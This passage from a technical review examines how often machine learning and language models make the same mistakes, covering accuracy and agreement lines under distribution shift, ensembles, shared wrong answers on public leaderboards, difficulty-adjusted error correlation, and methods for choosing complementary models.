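| Benchmark | 90% | 90% | 5% | 0.44 | 50% |
| New data, agreement follows accuracy | 70% | 70% | 15% | 0.29 | 50% |
| New data, agreement unchanged | 70% | 90% | 25% | 0.76 | 17% |

Phi therefore falls by about a third in this example despite a perfectly stable line, and redundancy stays exactly the same. The result is similar for pairs with slightly higher agreement. Models A and B would agree on 91% of items in a two-category task. If a line with a slope of 1 took them from 90% to 70% accuracy, phi would fall from 0.50 to 0.33 and redundancy would rise from 45% to 47%. So for a two-category task on which the line holds, the benchmark's redundancy would be a better guess for the new data than its phi.

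The line fails on Camelyon17, the only dataset in the first table with two categories. If two models both fall to 50% accuracy at the new hospital, their joint failure rate is half their agreement rate and could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Their scores on the familiar hospitals do little to narrow that range.

With more than two categories, agreement gives only a range. Take the same sum as before,

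X = agreement + 1 − accuracy₁ − accuracy₂.

The joint failure rate lies between X/2 and X, and can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. It equals X/2 if the models predict the same wrong category whenever both are wrong, and X if they never do. For two classifiers with 90% accuracy and 90% agreement, it lies between 5% and 10%, so redundancy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. At 70% accuracy and 70% agreement, it lies between 15% and 30%, and redundancy has the same range.

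Two ImageNet classifiers could therefore stay exactly on the line and still go from 50% redundancy to none, if they predicted the same wrong categories on the benchmark and different wrong ones on the new data. Such a complete change is unlikely, but agreement alone can't rule out that change or a smaller one.

### Why similar models end up on a line

One explanation for the straight lines is that the models are poor backups for one another. Mania and Sra say that a stronger model dominates a weaker one if it gets right everything that the weaker one gets right. This was nearly true of 66 ImageNet classifiers. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in about three-quarters of pairs, on fewer than 5%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the models nearly share a single order of difficulty.

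Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each dominates the weaker ones. The middle model correctly classifies every image the weakest does, plus another 10% of the images, and the strongest adds a further 10%. New data may contain more or fewer images of the kinds in these two groups. If both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, the middle model's new accuracy is still exactly halfway between the other two, so plotting the models' new accuracies against their old ones gives a straight line.

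The argument therefore needs a limit on how differently the groups can change. Mania and Sra looked at every pattern of answers from three models in which at least one model is right and at least one is wrong. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the share of images with a given pattern fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from additional changes of less than one percentage point. Within these limits, each group of 10% would become 6.9% to 13.8%, and the middle model would be at most 3.5 points off the line, or 5.5 points with the additional changes.

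Neither assumption alone is enough to keep the models near the line. If each model dominates the less accurate ones but the groups can change freely, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line. If the groups change only within the measured limits but the models err independently, the accuracies could become 65%, 57% and 83%, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line.

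The theory doesn't directly restrict the all-wrong rate, because its limits don't apply to images that all the models miss. For pairs, however, the measured limits restrict it indirectly. Suppose two classifiers each get 75% of ImageNet right, including 8% that the other gets wrong. Their joint failure rate is 17% and their redundancy is 32%. On ImageNetV2, each classifier's accuracy falls to 63%. At the upper limit, each would be the only one to get 12.6% of images right, so they would both fail on at least 24%. At the lower limit, they would both fail on 32%.

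At least seven of the twelve points of accuracy that each model loses would therefore become joint failures. Redundancy would be between 12% and 34%, so it could fall a lot but hardly improve. The accuracies and the 8% are invented, but the limits come from real classifiers on real images. These limits suggest that ImageNetV2 is harder mainly because it has more images that several models all miss.

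### Ensembles on the line

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether combining networks gives special protection against a shift. If it did, ensembles would do better on new data than single networks with the same benchmark accuracy, and their points would lie above the line. The study compared ensembles of four networks, which had the same design but different random starting points, with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet.

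The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that combined different architectures, drawn from a wide range, did no better.

By the ImageNetV2 line above, an ensemble that improves accuracy from 75% to 77% on ImageNet would improve it from about 62.9% to 65.2% on the new images, a slightly larger gain. But a larger single network with 77% accuracy on ImageNet should do just as well on the new images.

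Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network. The two systems had nearly the same average squared error on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a remake of it (0.210). They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on the original test and 0.76 on the remake. A better single network would apparently have avoided many of the mistakes that the ensemble corrected.

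These results come only from neural networks, and mostly from shifts on which single networks already follow a line, so they are little evidence of how an ensemble would perform at Camelyon17's new hospital. Each ensemble's members were also trained on the same data, whereas Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also varied the training data and objective. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, and note that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

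The same experiments are relevant to the idea that networks diverge where their training data don't constrain them. The members' probabilities differed more on shifted images than on the original ones because the shifted data contained more images that made each member uncertain. Among images about which the individual members were equally uncertain, their probabilities differed by nearly the same amount on both kinds of data.

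Disagreement among networks is therefore a less reliable sign of unfamiliar images than one might expect. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on images from nine other sources, including medical pictures and random noise. They measured disagreement as the spread of the networks' probabilities around their average. With every detector set to a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate averaged 79% for detection by disagreement and 62% for detection by a single network's uncertainty. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, the rates were 90% and 59%.

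This is because networks have to be confident to disagree strongly by this measure. Two networks disagree strongly if they give 99% to different categories, but not if both spread their probability over many categories. All five networks were uncertain about most unfamiliar images. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they mislead a trained network into a confident answer. On those images, disagreement worked better than the other measures of uncertainty.

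These results don't show that the networks would give the same answers on unfamiliar images. If one network gives two categories probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, Xia and Bouganis would measure almost no disagreement, yet the networks' top choices differ. So a small spread in the probabilities is poor evidence of high agreement for a system that acts on top choices.

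### Fine-tuned copies of one large model

The early experiments on agreement mostly used networks trained for the task over many passes through the data. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and adjust it briefly for a particular task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examined whether several adjusted copies of one such model still follow the agreement line.

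For image classification, the paper used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. It kept CLIP fixed and trained only a final layer, the head, which turns CLIP's output into categories. Copies of the classifier differed in one of three ways: the head's random starting values, the order of the training images, or which random tenth of them each copy saw.

Accuracy followed a line in all three cases, but only different starting values reliably put agreement on the same line. With a different order or different training images, the copies agreed nearly as often on new data as on the original data, even though their accuracy had fallen. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy predictions from the agreement line had an average error of 15% with different starting values, compared with 37% with different orders and 36% with different training images. (These are percentages of the true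 accuracy.)

This failure matters more for redundancy than the inaccurate predictions do. If accuracy falls and agreement doesn't, the copies must be making more of the same mistakes. In the two-category example above, this raises phi from 0.44 to 0.76 and cuts redundancy from 50% to 17%. The size of the effect in practice depends on how often the copies agree initially. But the copies here did not diverge enough on new data even though each was trained on a different tenth of the data, which sounds like a sensible way to make them independent.

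Networks trained from scratch followed the agreement line whatever source of randomness made them differ. The paper's explanation is that briefly adjusted copies stay close to the original model and may behave like it on unfamiliar data. A line that holds for one kind of training can therefore fail for another, even on the same images.

### Spurious cues and reversed lines

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 sets of new data. For the method based on the agreement line, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 sets and reached 0.996 on ImageNetV2. On Camelyon17 it was −0.64, so models with higher predicted accuracy tended to have lower true accuracy.

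The methods did particularly badly when the new data consisted of a subgroup for which a familiar cue is misleading. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, most blond people in the training data are women, but the test contains only blond men. The agreement method's rank correlation was 0.16 on this test, 0.47 for waterbirds photographed on land, and −0.53 for chest X-rays of women who were ill. Each figure comes from only 30 models, so the exact values are uncertain, but the other methods mostly failed on these data too.

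Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate blond hair with women and therefore classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. With two categories, agreement alone can't distinguish models that are usually right from models that are usually wrong. Two models that err independently agree on 82% of items whether both are 90% accurate or both are 10% accurate. Below 50% accuracy, agreement rises as accuracy falls because the models increasingly agree on the wrong answer.

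Testing on a narrow group doesn't fully explain the failure. Yu and colleagues tested the agreement method on one category at a time from PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups were equally narrow but had no strong misleading cue, and the method's rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.92.

The accuracy line can slope downwards, so that models with higher benchmark accuracy do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining a misleading cue with wrong labels in the training data. In one experiment, they used satellite pictures in which the region predicted the category during training but not in the test. They also changed training labels at random with 50% probability, and trained more than 400 networks in various ways.

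Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data were negatively correlated among networks that had memorized every training label, including the wrong ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fully memorized the wrong labels, for example because training had stopped early. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was also positive with little label noise and negative with a lot.

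According to the paper's theory, memorizing can do this because a network has to use features unrelated to the category to fit a wrong label. These features do little harm on the benchmark, but a shift that changes many of them at once can change the category the network predicts. More training data can increase the harm because it adds more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the new one.

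Most datasets have far fewer than half their labels wrong, and Sanyal and colleagues compare the models' accuracies, not how often they fail on the same images. But a reversed line would be a problem for someone assembling an ensemble however correlated the models' errors were, because selecting the models with the highest benchmark accuracy would mean selecting the ones that do worst on the new data.

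## What have experiments with language models found?

Most studies of language models measure how similar the models' mistakes are on one set of questions, but don't test the same models on new data. Kim and colleagues measured this similarity using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options.

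When two models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of model pairs on Helm and all pairs on Hugging Face. The gap between 60% and 42% comes mostly from the difference in the number of answer options. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the two figures become 0.40 and 0.34.

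Tempting wrong options could account for much of this agreement. If about three-quarters of the models that miss a four-option question choose the same wrong option, that alone produces a match rate of 60%. On ten-option questions, the match rate reaches 42% if 64% of the models that miss choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike and ignores differences in difficulty.

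Some pairs of models make errors too similar for this explanation to account for. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,000, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who bought both to have two independent suppliers would have gained almost no protection.

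### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when both are wrong. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face; Helm lacked consistent information about architectures. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models from different companies.

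Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The table gives the regression's predictions for two otherwise average models from different companies, which on Hugging Face also have different architectures.

| Accuracy of both models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 39% |
| Average | 60% | 40% |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% | 45% |

Better models choose the same wrong answers more often, although on Hugging Face the increase is small and occurs only among above-average models. The features in the regression explain 61% of the variation among pairs of models on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face.

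To account for how often both models are wrong, Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions that at least one of the two missed. On Helm, the share of these questions with the same wrong answer still rises with accuracy, from 23% for two models one standard deviation below average to 32% for two models one standard deviation above. On Hugging Face it is 26% in both cases, so when at least one model was wrong, strong pairs were no more likely than weak pairs to share the mistake. This is still compatible with a growing correlation, because independent errors would overlap less as accuracy rose.

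Shared wrong answers distort accuracy estimates when one model grades another without an answer key. Kim and colleagues found that this grading overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and understated that of stronger ones. For example, model A from the first section gets 90% of questions right, and model C gets 80% right and misses everything A misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of their shared misses, their answers match on 86% of questions. With A as the grader, C would therefore score 86%, six points above its true accuracy. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, C would score only about 73%.

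In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm used one of the models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. This shows that the models made similar judgments, but those judgments may have been right, since some of these applicants were probably poor candidates.

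The researchers rated 450 résumé and job pairs themselves and measured the models' errors against those ratings. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. However, both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating raises the correlation, just as the shared outcome did in Spiro's forecasting study.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

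Goel and colleagues used CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement, to examine how similarity between models changes with accuracy. They analyzed 130 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to models from other developers in its group. Excluding models from the same developer keeps closely related models from inflating the result.

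Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subject categories. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Results from models with an unusual architecture called Mamba gave little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone would make errors more diverse.

Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty might explain the trend. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. This is a weak test, because in Eckhardt and Lee's theory the correlation comes from variation in difficulty between questions, and difficulty can vary as much among hard questions as among easy ones.

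An invented example shows that question difficulty alone can produce such a trend. Half of the questions on a ten-option test are easy and half are hard. Within each half, models of the same strength have the same chance of answering each question correctly. Their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options.

| Models | Right on easy half | Right on hard half | Accuracy | CAPA (chosen answers) |
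|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Strong | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.15 |

The weak models guess on every question, so their accuracy is the same on easy and hard ones. The medium models answer most easy questions correctly, so their errors are concentrated in the hard half. This raises CAPA, which falls again once models start answering the hard questions correctly. A trend found among weak and medium models may therefore reverse among strong ones, even if the models' relation to one another hasn't changed.

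CAPA's use of probabilities could also contribute. In the first section's example, a model with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy had a CAPA of 0.39 with an exact copy of itself. With 70% confidence and accuracy, it would be only 0.14. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity measures. They also report that CAPA shows the trends most clearly, as one would expect if growing confidence added to them.

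Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues repeated their analysis with a model of item difficulty, so it is unclear how much of the trend would remain if they had. Both papers are from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. A 2026 study by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, described below, includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 and finds that models still share more wrong answers than expected by chance. But it adjusts for accuracy and does not report whether the best models are the most alike.

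### What remains after adjusting for difficulty

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) used existing records of 395 models on 27,842 questions and adjusted the models' errors for question difficulty. The median CAPA between two models was 0.498. After the adjustment, the median correlation between their remaining errors was −0.018. This study and a follow-up are self-published working papers from Future Shock, a website about AI, and neither has been peer-reviewed.

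The adjustment uses a standard item-response model from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Then

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The residual is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus this probability. If two such models both miss the hard question, their residuals are only −0.12 each, so the shared failure adds little to the correlation. It adds much more if they both miss the easy question, because their residuals are then −0.88 each.

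Zinner concludes that most of the raw similarity is consistent with shared difficulty. The drop from 0.498 to −0.018 is not decisive evidence for this, because a standard fit of this kind almost guarantees an average near zero. The fit sets each question's difficulty so that the expected number of right answers matches the actual number. The models' residuals on that question then add up to zero, so positive residuals for some models must be offset by negative ones for others. This makes the average covariance between two models' residuals slightly negative, whatever the models have in common.

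The median could still have been well above or below zero, because Zinner calculated it from only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs, about 4%. The other pairs had too few questions in common. This is some evidence against a strong extra link between typical pairs, but it can't rule out a weakness that nearly all the models share. The two figures also measure different things, since CAPA considers which answer a model gives and the residual correlation uses only whether it was right.

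Zinner also had ten models answer the same 1,500 new questions. After adjustment for difficulty, models from different families still had a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093). When Zinner grouped models by their failures, the groups hardly matched the developers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance, the match was 0.012 in the older data and −0.071 in the new data. This fits the small company effects that Kim and colleagues found, and it means that counting suppliers is a poor way to estimate redundancy.

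### When every model receives the same bad input

The same study also tested the effect of faults in the models' inputs. A severe conflict between instructions multiplied joint failure by 4.3 (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Milder, recoverable faults had little or no clear effect. When models received the same wrong evidence, dependence rose modestly in one older panel, but the results for a newer panel were compatible with no change.

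Joint failures can rise because the models' failures become more strongly correlated, because each model performs worse, or both. If two models fail independently and each starts to fail 2.1 times as often, their joint failure rate also becomes about 4.3 times as high. Zinner presents the conflict as a way models' failures can become synchronized, and notes that the experiment does not show how common such conflicts are in practice.

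The follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), separates the two effects much better. Zinner tested eight routes, each a particular model from a particular provider, on corrupted tasks involving arithmetic, constraints, information extraction and calls to software tools. In one condition, all eight routes received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each route received a version drawn at random from the same pool. Each route therefore faced the same kinds of corruption in both conditions, which differed only in whether the routes shared a version.

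To succeed, a route had to report the corruption, locate it, and supply the repair in a required form. This test is strict because a route could fail it and still give the right final answer. The table shows the results for the 1,677 groups of tasks with complete data.

| | Separate corruptions | Same corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of the routes | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| At least four of eight fail | 69.7% | 69.0% |
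| All eight fail | 4.6% | 7.0% |

The average failure rate rose by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance (interval −0.1 to 1.5). But the number of tasks on which all eight routes failed rose from 77 to 117, an increase of 2.4 points (interval 0.9 to 3.8). For a system that needs one successful repair out of eight attempts, that is about 50% more failures. Someone who monitored only the routes' average performance would have missed this increase.

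Eight independent routes that each fail 59.2% of the time would all fail on 1.5% of tasks. Even with separate corruptions, all eight routes failed together more often than that. Most of the gap between 1.5% and 7.0% therefore existed before the routes shared a corruption, probably because some tasks were hard for every route.

The study's main statistic is the variance of the share of routes that fail, divided by the variance expected if routes failed independently. For equally accurate models, this ratio is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and dividing n by it gives the effective number of models. Sharing the corruption multiplied the ratio by 1.129 (interval 1.060 to 1.203), which would reduce the effective number by about 11%. For wrong final answers, the multiplier was 1.061 (interval 0.992 to 1.135), so sharing the corruption may not have affected those at all.

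The study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result. Its protocol required weighting each group of items equally, but the analysis weighted each item equally. Zinner also skipped a required check, before data collection, that there would be enough usable cases, and the study fails that check in retrospect. Zinner made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is a plausible demonstration of what sharing an input can do, but it needs a replication that follows the protocol.

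### What carries over to another task

Kim and colleagues found similar patterns on both leaderboards, but this is weak evidence that error correlations carry over from one benchmark to another. Both leaderboards use exam questions of the kind found in MMLU, and they tested different collections of models. The Hugging Face models were all openly available and included many modified versions of the same originals, while Helm also included closed commercial models. On both leaderboards, accurate models tend to agree more on wrong answers, but that doesn't show that a particular pair with unusually similar errors on one would have unusually similar errors on the other.

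In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied correlated errors on several tasks. They work for insurers, which have an interest in whether many customers' systems could fail at once. For one task, they adapted eight openly available language models to classify the sentiment of sentences from financial news. These models' errors were more widely correlated than those of a set of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models' similar architecture, but the two sets of models were tested on different data, and ambiguous sentences could have the same effect.

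They then adapted the models to three more collections of text and compared average error rates. On three of the four collections (two about finance and one about emotions), the original models that led to lower error rates on one collection also tended to do so on the other two. The fourth collection, which asks for the topic of a news article, fit this pattern less well. This is a correlation between scores, like the one Epoch AI measures. It suggests that a good starting model is good for several related tasks, but it does not show whether two models that fail on the same financial sentences also fail on the same messages about emotions.

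### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

The most direct evidence that differences between models on one kind of task can predict shared errors on others comes from Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They first gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model, about 190,000 in all.

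To compare two responses, they used a program that compresses text by finding patterns in it. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can store both together in much less space than it needs for each separately. With C(x) and C(y) as the compressed sizes of the two texts and C(xy) as the size of both joined together,

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y).

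For example, suppose the texts take up 400 and 500 bytes on their own. If they take up 800 bytes together, the distance is 400 / 500, or 0.8. If they take up only 560, it is 160 / 500, or 0.32.

This distance also depends on things such as how often each character occurs. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes (the units in which a computer stores text) of every response 20 times and calculated the distances between the shuffled versions. Shuffling keeps the characters' frequencies roughly intact but destroys their order. For each prompt, the researchers predicted the original distances from the shuffled ones and subtracted the predictions from the actual distances. A positive difference means that two models arrange their text more differently than expected from the characters they use.

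Next, they tested the same models five times on each question in ten benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult expert questions). For each of the 703 pairs of models, they calculated the rate of identical wrong answers described in the first section, adjusted for the pair's error rates and for how common those wrong answers were among the other models.

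Finally, Tieman and Markou ranked the pairs by distance and by shared errors. They removed from both rankings whatever they could predict from the two models' accuracy, the gap between their accuracies, and the similarity in meaning of their responses, and then correlated what remained. The correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with an interval of −0.309 to −0.122, so pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors.

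The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452. All ten results come from the same 38 models, so they are not independent confirmations of the effect. When the researchers accounted for the choice of models, the interval for the correlation excluded zero on only four benchmarks.

The relationship is still weak. Squaring −0.216 gives 0.047, so on a typical benchmark the distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the adjustments. If the data are roughly normally distributed and two pairs are alike in accuracy and in the meaning of their responses, the pair with the larger distance will have fewer shared errors about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

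The measure looks more useful for large groups of pairs. The average level of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the smallest distances to 0.086 among those with the largest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Even the most distant pairs therefore shared more errors, on average, than expected by chance.

The result also depends on how the analysis is done. Without the adjustment for meaning, the average correlation is −0.148. If the adjustment for accuracy uses raw values in a straight-line formula instead of ranks, the correlation shrinks to −0.026. The original compression distance, before the correction from shuffled text, has a correlation of +0.101, so a user who relied on it would choose pairs with slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou give reasons for their choices, including that the relation between accuracy and shared errors fits ranks better,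 but it would still be valuable to test those choices on a new set of models.

They did not combine any models into an ensemble, and they leave the question of whether choosing distant models improves an ensemble to future work. Voting should work better among models that give the same wrong answer less often, but one such model may not necessarily be a better backup for another.

### Do pairs keep their ranking?

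Someone who uses a benchmark to choose models needs to know whether the pairs with the least correlated errors on that benchmark also have the least correlated errors on other data. The natural test is to rank the same pairs by error correlation on two benchmarks and compare the rankings. None of the studies described here reports such a test, although other researchers may have run one.

Tieman and Markou's result links shared errors on each benchmark to a distance measured on other text, so it doesn't settle whether shared errors on one benchmark predict shared errors on another. If that distance were the only source of correlation between shared errors on two benchmarks, and correlated at −0.216 with shared errors on each, the correlation between the benchmarks would be only 0.216², or about 0.05. Other causes that affect both benchmarks could make it much higher.

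The data for a direct test already exist. Tieman and Markou have results for the same models on ten benchmarks, and Goel and colleagues used records from the same leaderboard for MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. The test would have to exclude obviously related models. On Helm, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and one was a version of the other that could also process images. Pairs like this would probably rank near the top for agreement on any benchmark, which would make the rankings look stable without helping anyone choose between unrelated models.

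The test would also have to separate the effects of particular pairings from those of individual models. In Tieman and Markou's data, 61% to 85% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared errors comes from the individual models, because some models share errors with nearly all the others. If only this part of the variation carried over to new data, a benchmark could help people avoid such models but would help little in finding two that complement each other.

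## Does choosing models with low benchmark correlation pay off?

Choosing models with less correlated errors improves their combined accuracy on the benchmark itself, provided that they are about as accurate as the alternatives. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested this by pairing ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with other models that were between 74% and 78% accurate. Some of these differed from ResNet-50 only in their random starting point, while others differed in training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. The more the training differed, the more often exactly one model of the pair was right, and the more accurate the pair was together. ResNet-50 alone was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, which learned from a separate collection of pictures and text, was 75.5% accurate. Together they reached 83.4%.

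The gain depends on how a pair settles its disagreements. Let x be the share of items that exactly one model gets right, and c the share of those on which the pair gives that model's answer. The models' average error rate is their joint failure rate plus half of x, and the pair's is roughly the joint failure rate plus (1 − c) × x. So

error rate of the pair = average error rate of the models − (c − ½) × x.

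If a pair of models settles every disagreement by a coin toss, c is ½ and the pair is no more accurate than the average of its two members, however weakly their errors are correlated. Combining ResNet-50 and ALIGN gave an accuracy 7.4 points above their average. If exactly one of them was right on, say, 25% of the images, the pair must have followed the right one about 80% of the time, a c of about 0.8.

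It could do this because the models' confidence helped show which one was right. But when two copies of ResNet-50 differed only in their starting point, neither was noticeably more confident on the images that it alone got right. By contrast, a version of CLIP was better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on nature, and each tended to be more confident where it alone was right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore found that c rose with x as training methods diverged.

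A weaker partner lowers the average by half the gap in accuracy, so it has to contribute more to be worth adding:

| Better model | Partner | Accuracy together | Gain over their average | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (76.5%) | ALIGN (75.5%) | 83.4% | 7.4 points | 6.9 points |
| EfficientNet-B3 (80.9%) | ALIGN (75.5%) | 84.9% | 6.7 points | 4.0 points |
| ResNet-50 (76.2%) | CLIP (63.3%) | 77.7% | 8.0 points | 1.5 points |
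| BiT (82.9%) | ALIGN (75.5%) | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |

(The paper gives both 76.5% and 76.2% for ResNet-50.) The pair with CLIP gains the most over its members' average accuracy, but most of that gain makes up for CLIP's lower accuracy. Larger groups can do better. The researchers reached 86.7% by starting with BiT and adding only models with less than 78% accuracy. They chose each addition for the accuracy of the resulting ensemble, not for low correlation.

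### Choosing language models by the information they add

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proposes a way to pick a few language models from a larger pool. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The method has four steps:

1. Collect every model's answers to a set of labelled true-or-false statements.
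2. For each model not yet in the group, estimate how many bits of uncertainty its answer would remove for someone who already knows the group's answers. This comes from counting how often each combination of answers occurs with a true statement and with a false one.
3. Add the model that removes the most uncertainty, and repeat until the group is large enough. The method is called greedy because it never reconsiders an earlier choice.
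4. For a new statement, look up the group's combination of answers and return the label that occurred with it more often.

The researchers turned each multiple-choice question into one true and one false statement. They estimated the counts on a random 80% of the statements and tested the group on the rest. The table gives the error rates for MMLU and for MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

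| Group | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model alone | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| Five most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Five chosen by added information | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| All models (12 for MedMCQA, 13 for MMLU) | 18.8% | 17.1% |

The method probably helps a little. Its error rate is 0.7 points lower than that of the five most accurate models on both tests, which for MMLU is about 14 of the 2,000 test statements. Each error rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8 points across repetitions, although some of this variation affects all the methods alike. With a simple majority vote instead of the lookup, the five most accurate models had an error rate of 14.7% on MMLU, which narrows the gap to 0.5 points.

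Adding a second model barely changed the error rate on either test, as one would expect when models give only true-or-false answers. When two models disagree, usually the only way to choose is to trust the one that is more accurate overall, so the pair just repeats the better model's answers. With a third model, the other two can outvote the better one. Adding just a second image classifier could help because the classifiers' confidence showed which one to trust on a particular image.

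Using all thirteen models did worse than using the best one alone. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 combinations of answers, but the method had only 8,000 MMLU statements to learn from, so many combinations were rare or missing. A vote weighted by accuracy avoids this problem, but its error rate with all thirteen models was still 16.1%.

### Why a search for low overlap finds weak models

The same paper tested a rule that rewards accuracy but penalizes overlap between a candidate's answers and the group's. On MMLU, the first choice under this rule was GPT-4.1 (85.0% accurate in one of the runs). The third was GPT-4.1 nano, although it was only 69.2% accurate and ranked twelfth of thirteen. A majority vote among five models chosen this way was wrong on 20.0% of statements, compared with 14.7% for the five most accurate.

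The rule goes wrong because accurate models give the same answers when they are right. If a model's errors don't depend on whether the statement is true or false, the paper shows that

information added = information by itself − overlap in answers + overlap in errors.

The rule leaves out the last term. Suppose the group so far is model A from the first section, with an accuracy of 90%. The candidates are model B, with the same accuracy and a phi of 0.5 with A, a 60% accurate model whose errors are independent of A's, and an exact copy of A. In bits:

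| Candidate | Information by itself | Overlap in answers | Overlap in errors | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weak independent model | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Copy of A | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0 |

Without the last term, B scores −0.03 and the weak model scores 0.01, so the rule picks the weak model even though B adds about eight times as much information. Despite the plus sign, shared errors are not useful in themselves, because they also increase the overlap in answers. For example, the copy shares every error but adds no information.

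The same problem would arise with the fifteen models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which grouped them by how often they chose the same option. The four most accurate formed a tight cluster, and the two least accurate (58.4% and 57.7%) were the furthest from all the others. Someone looking for a model that seldom agreed with the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would probably have chosen one of those two.

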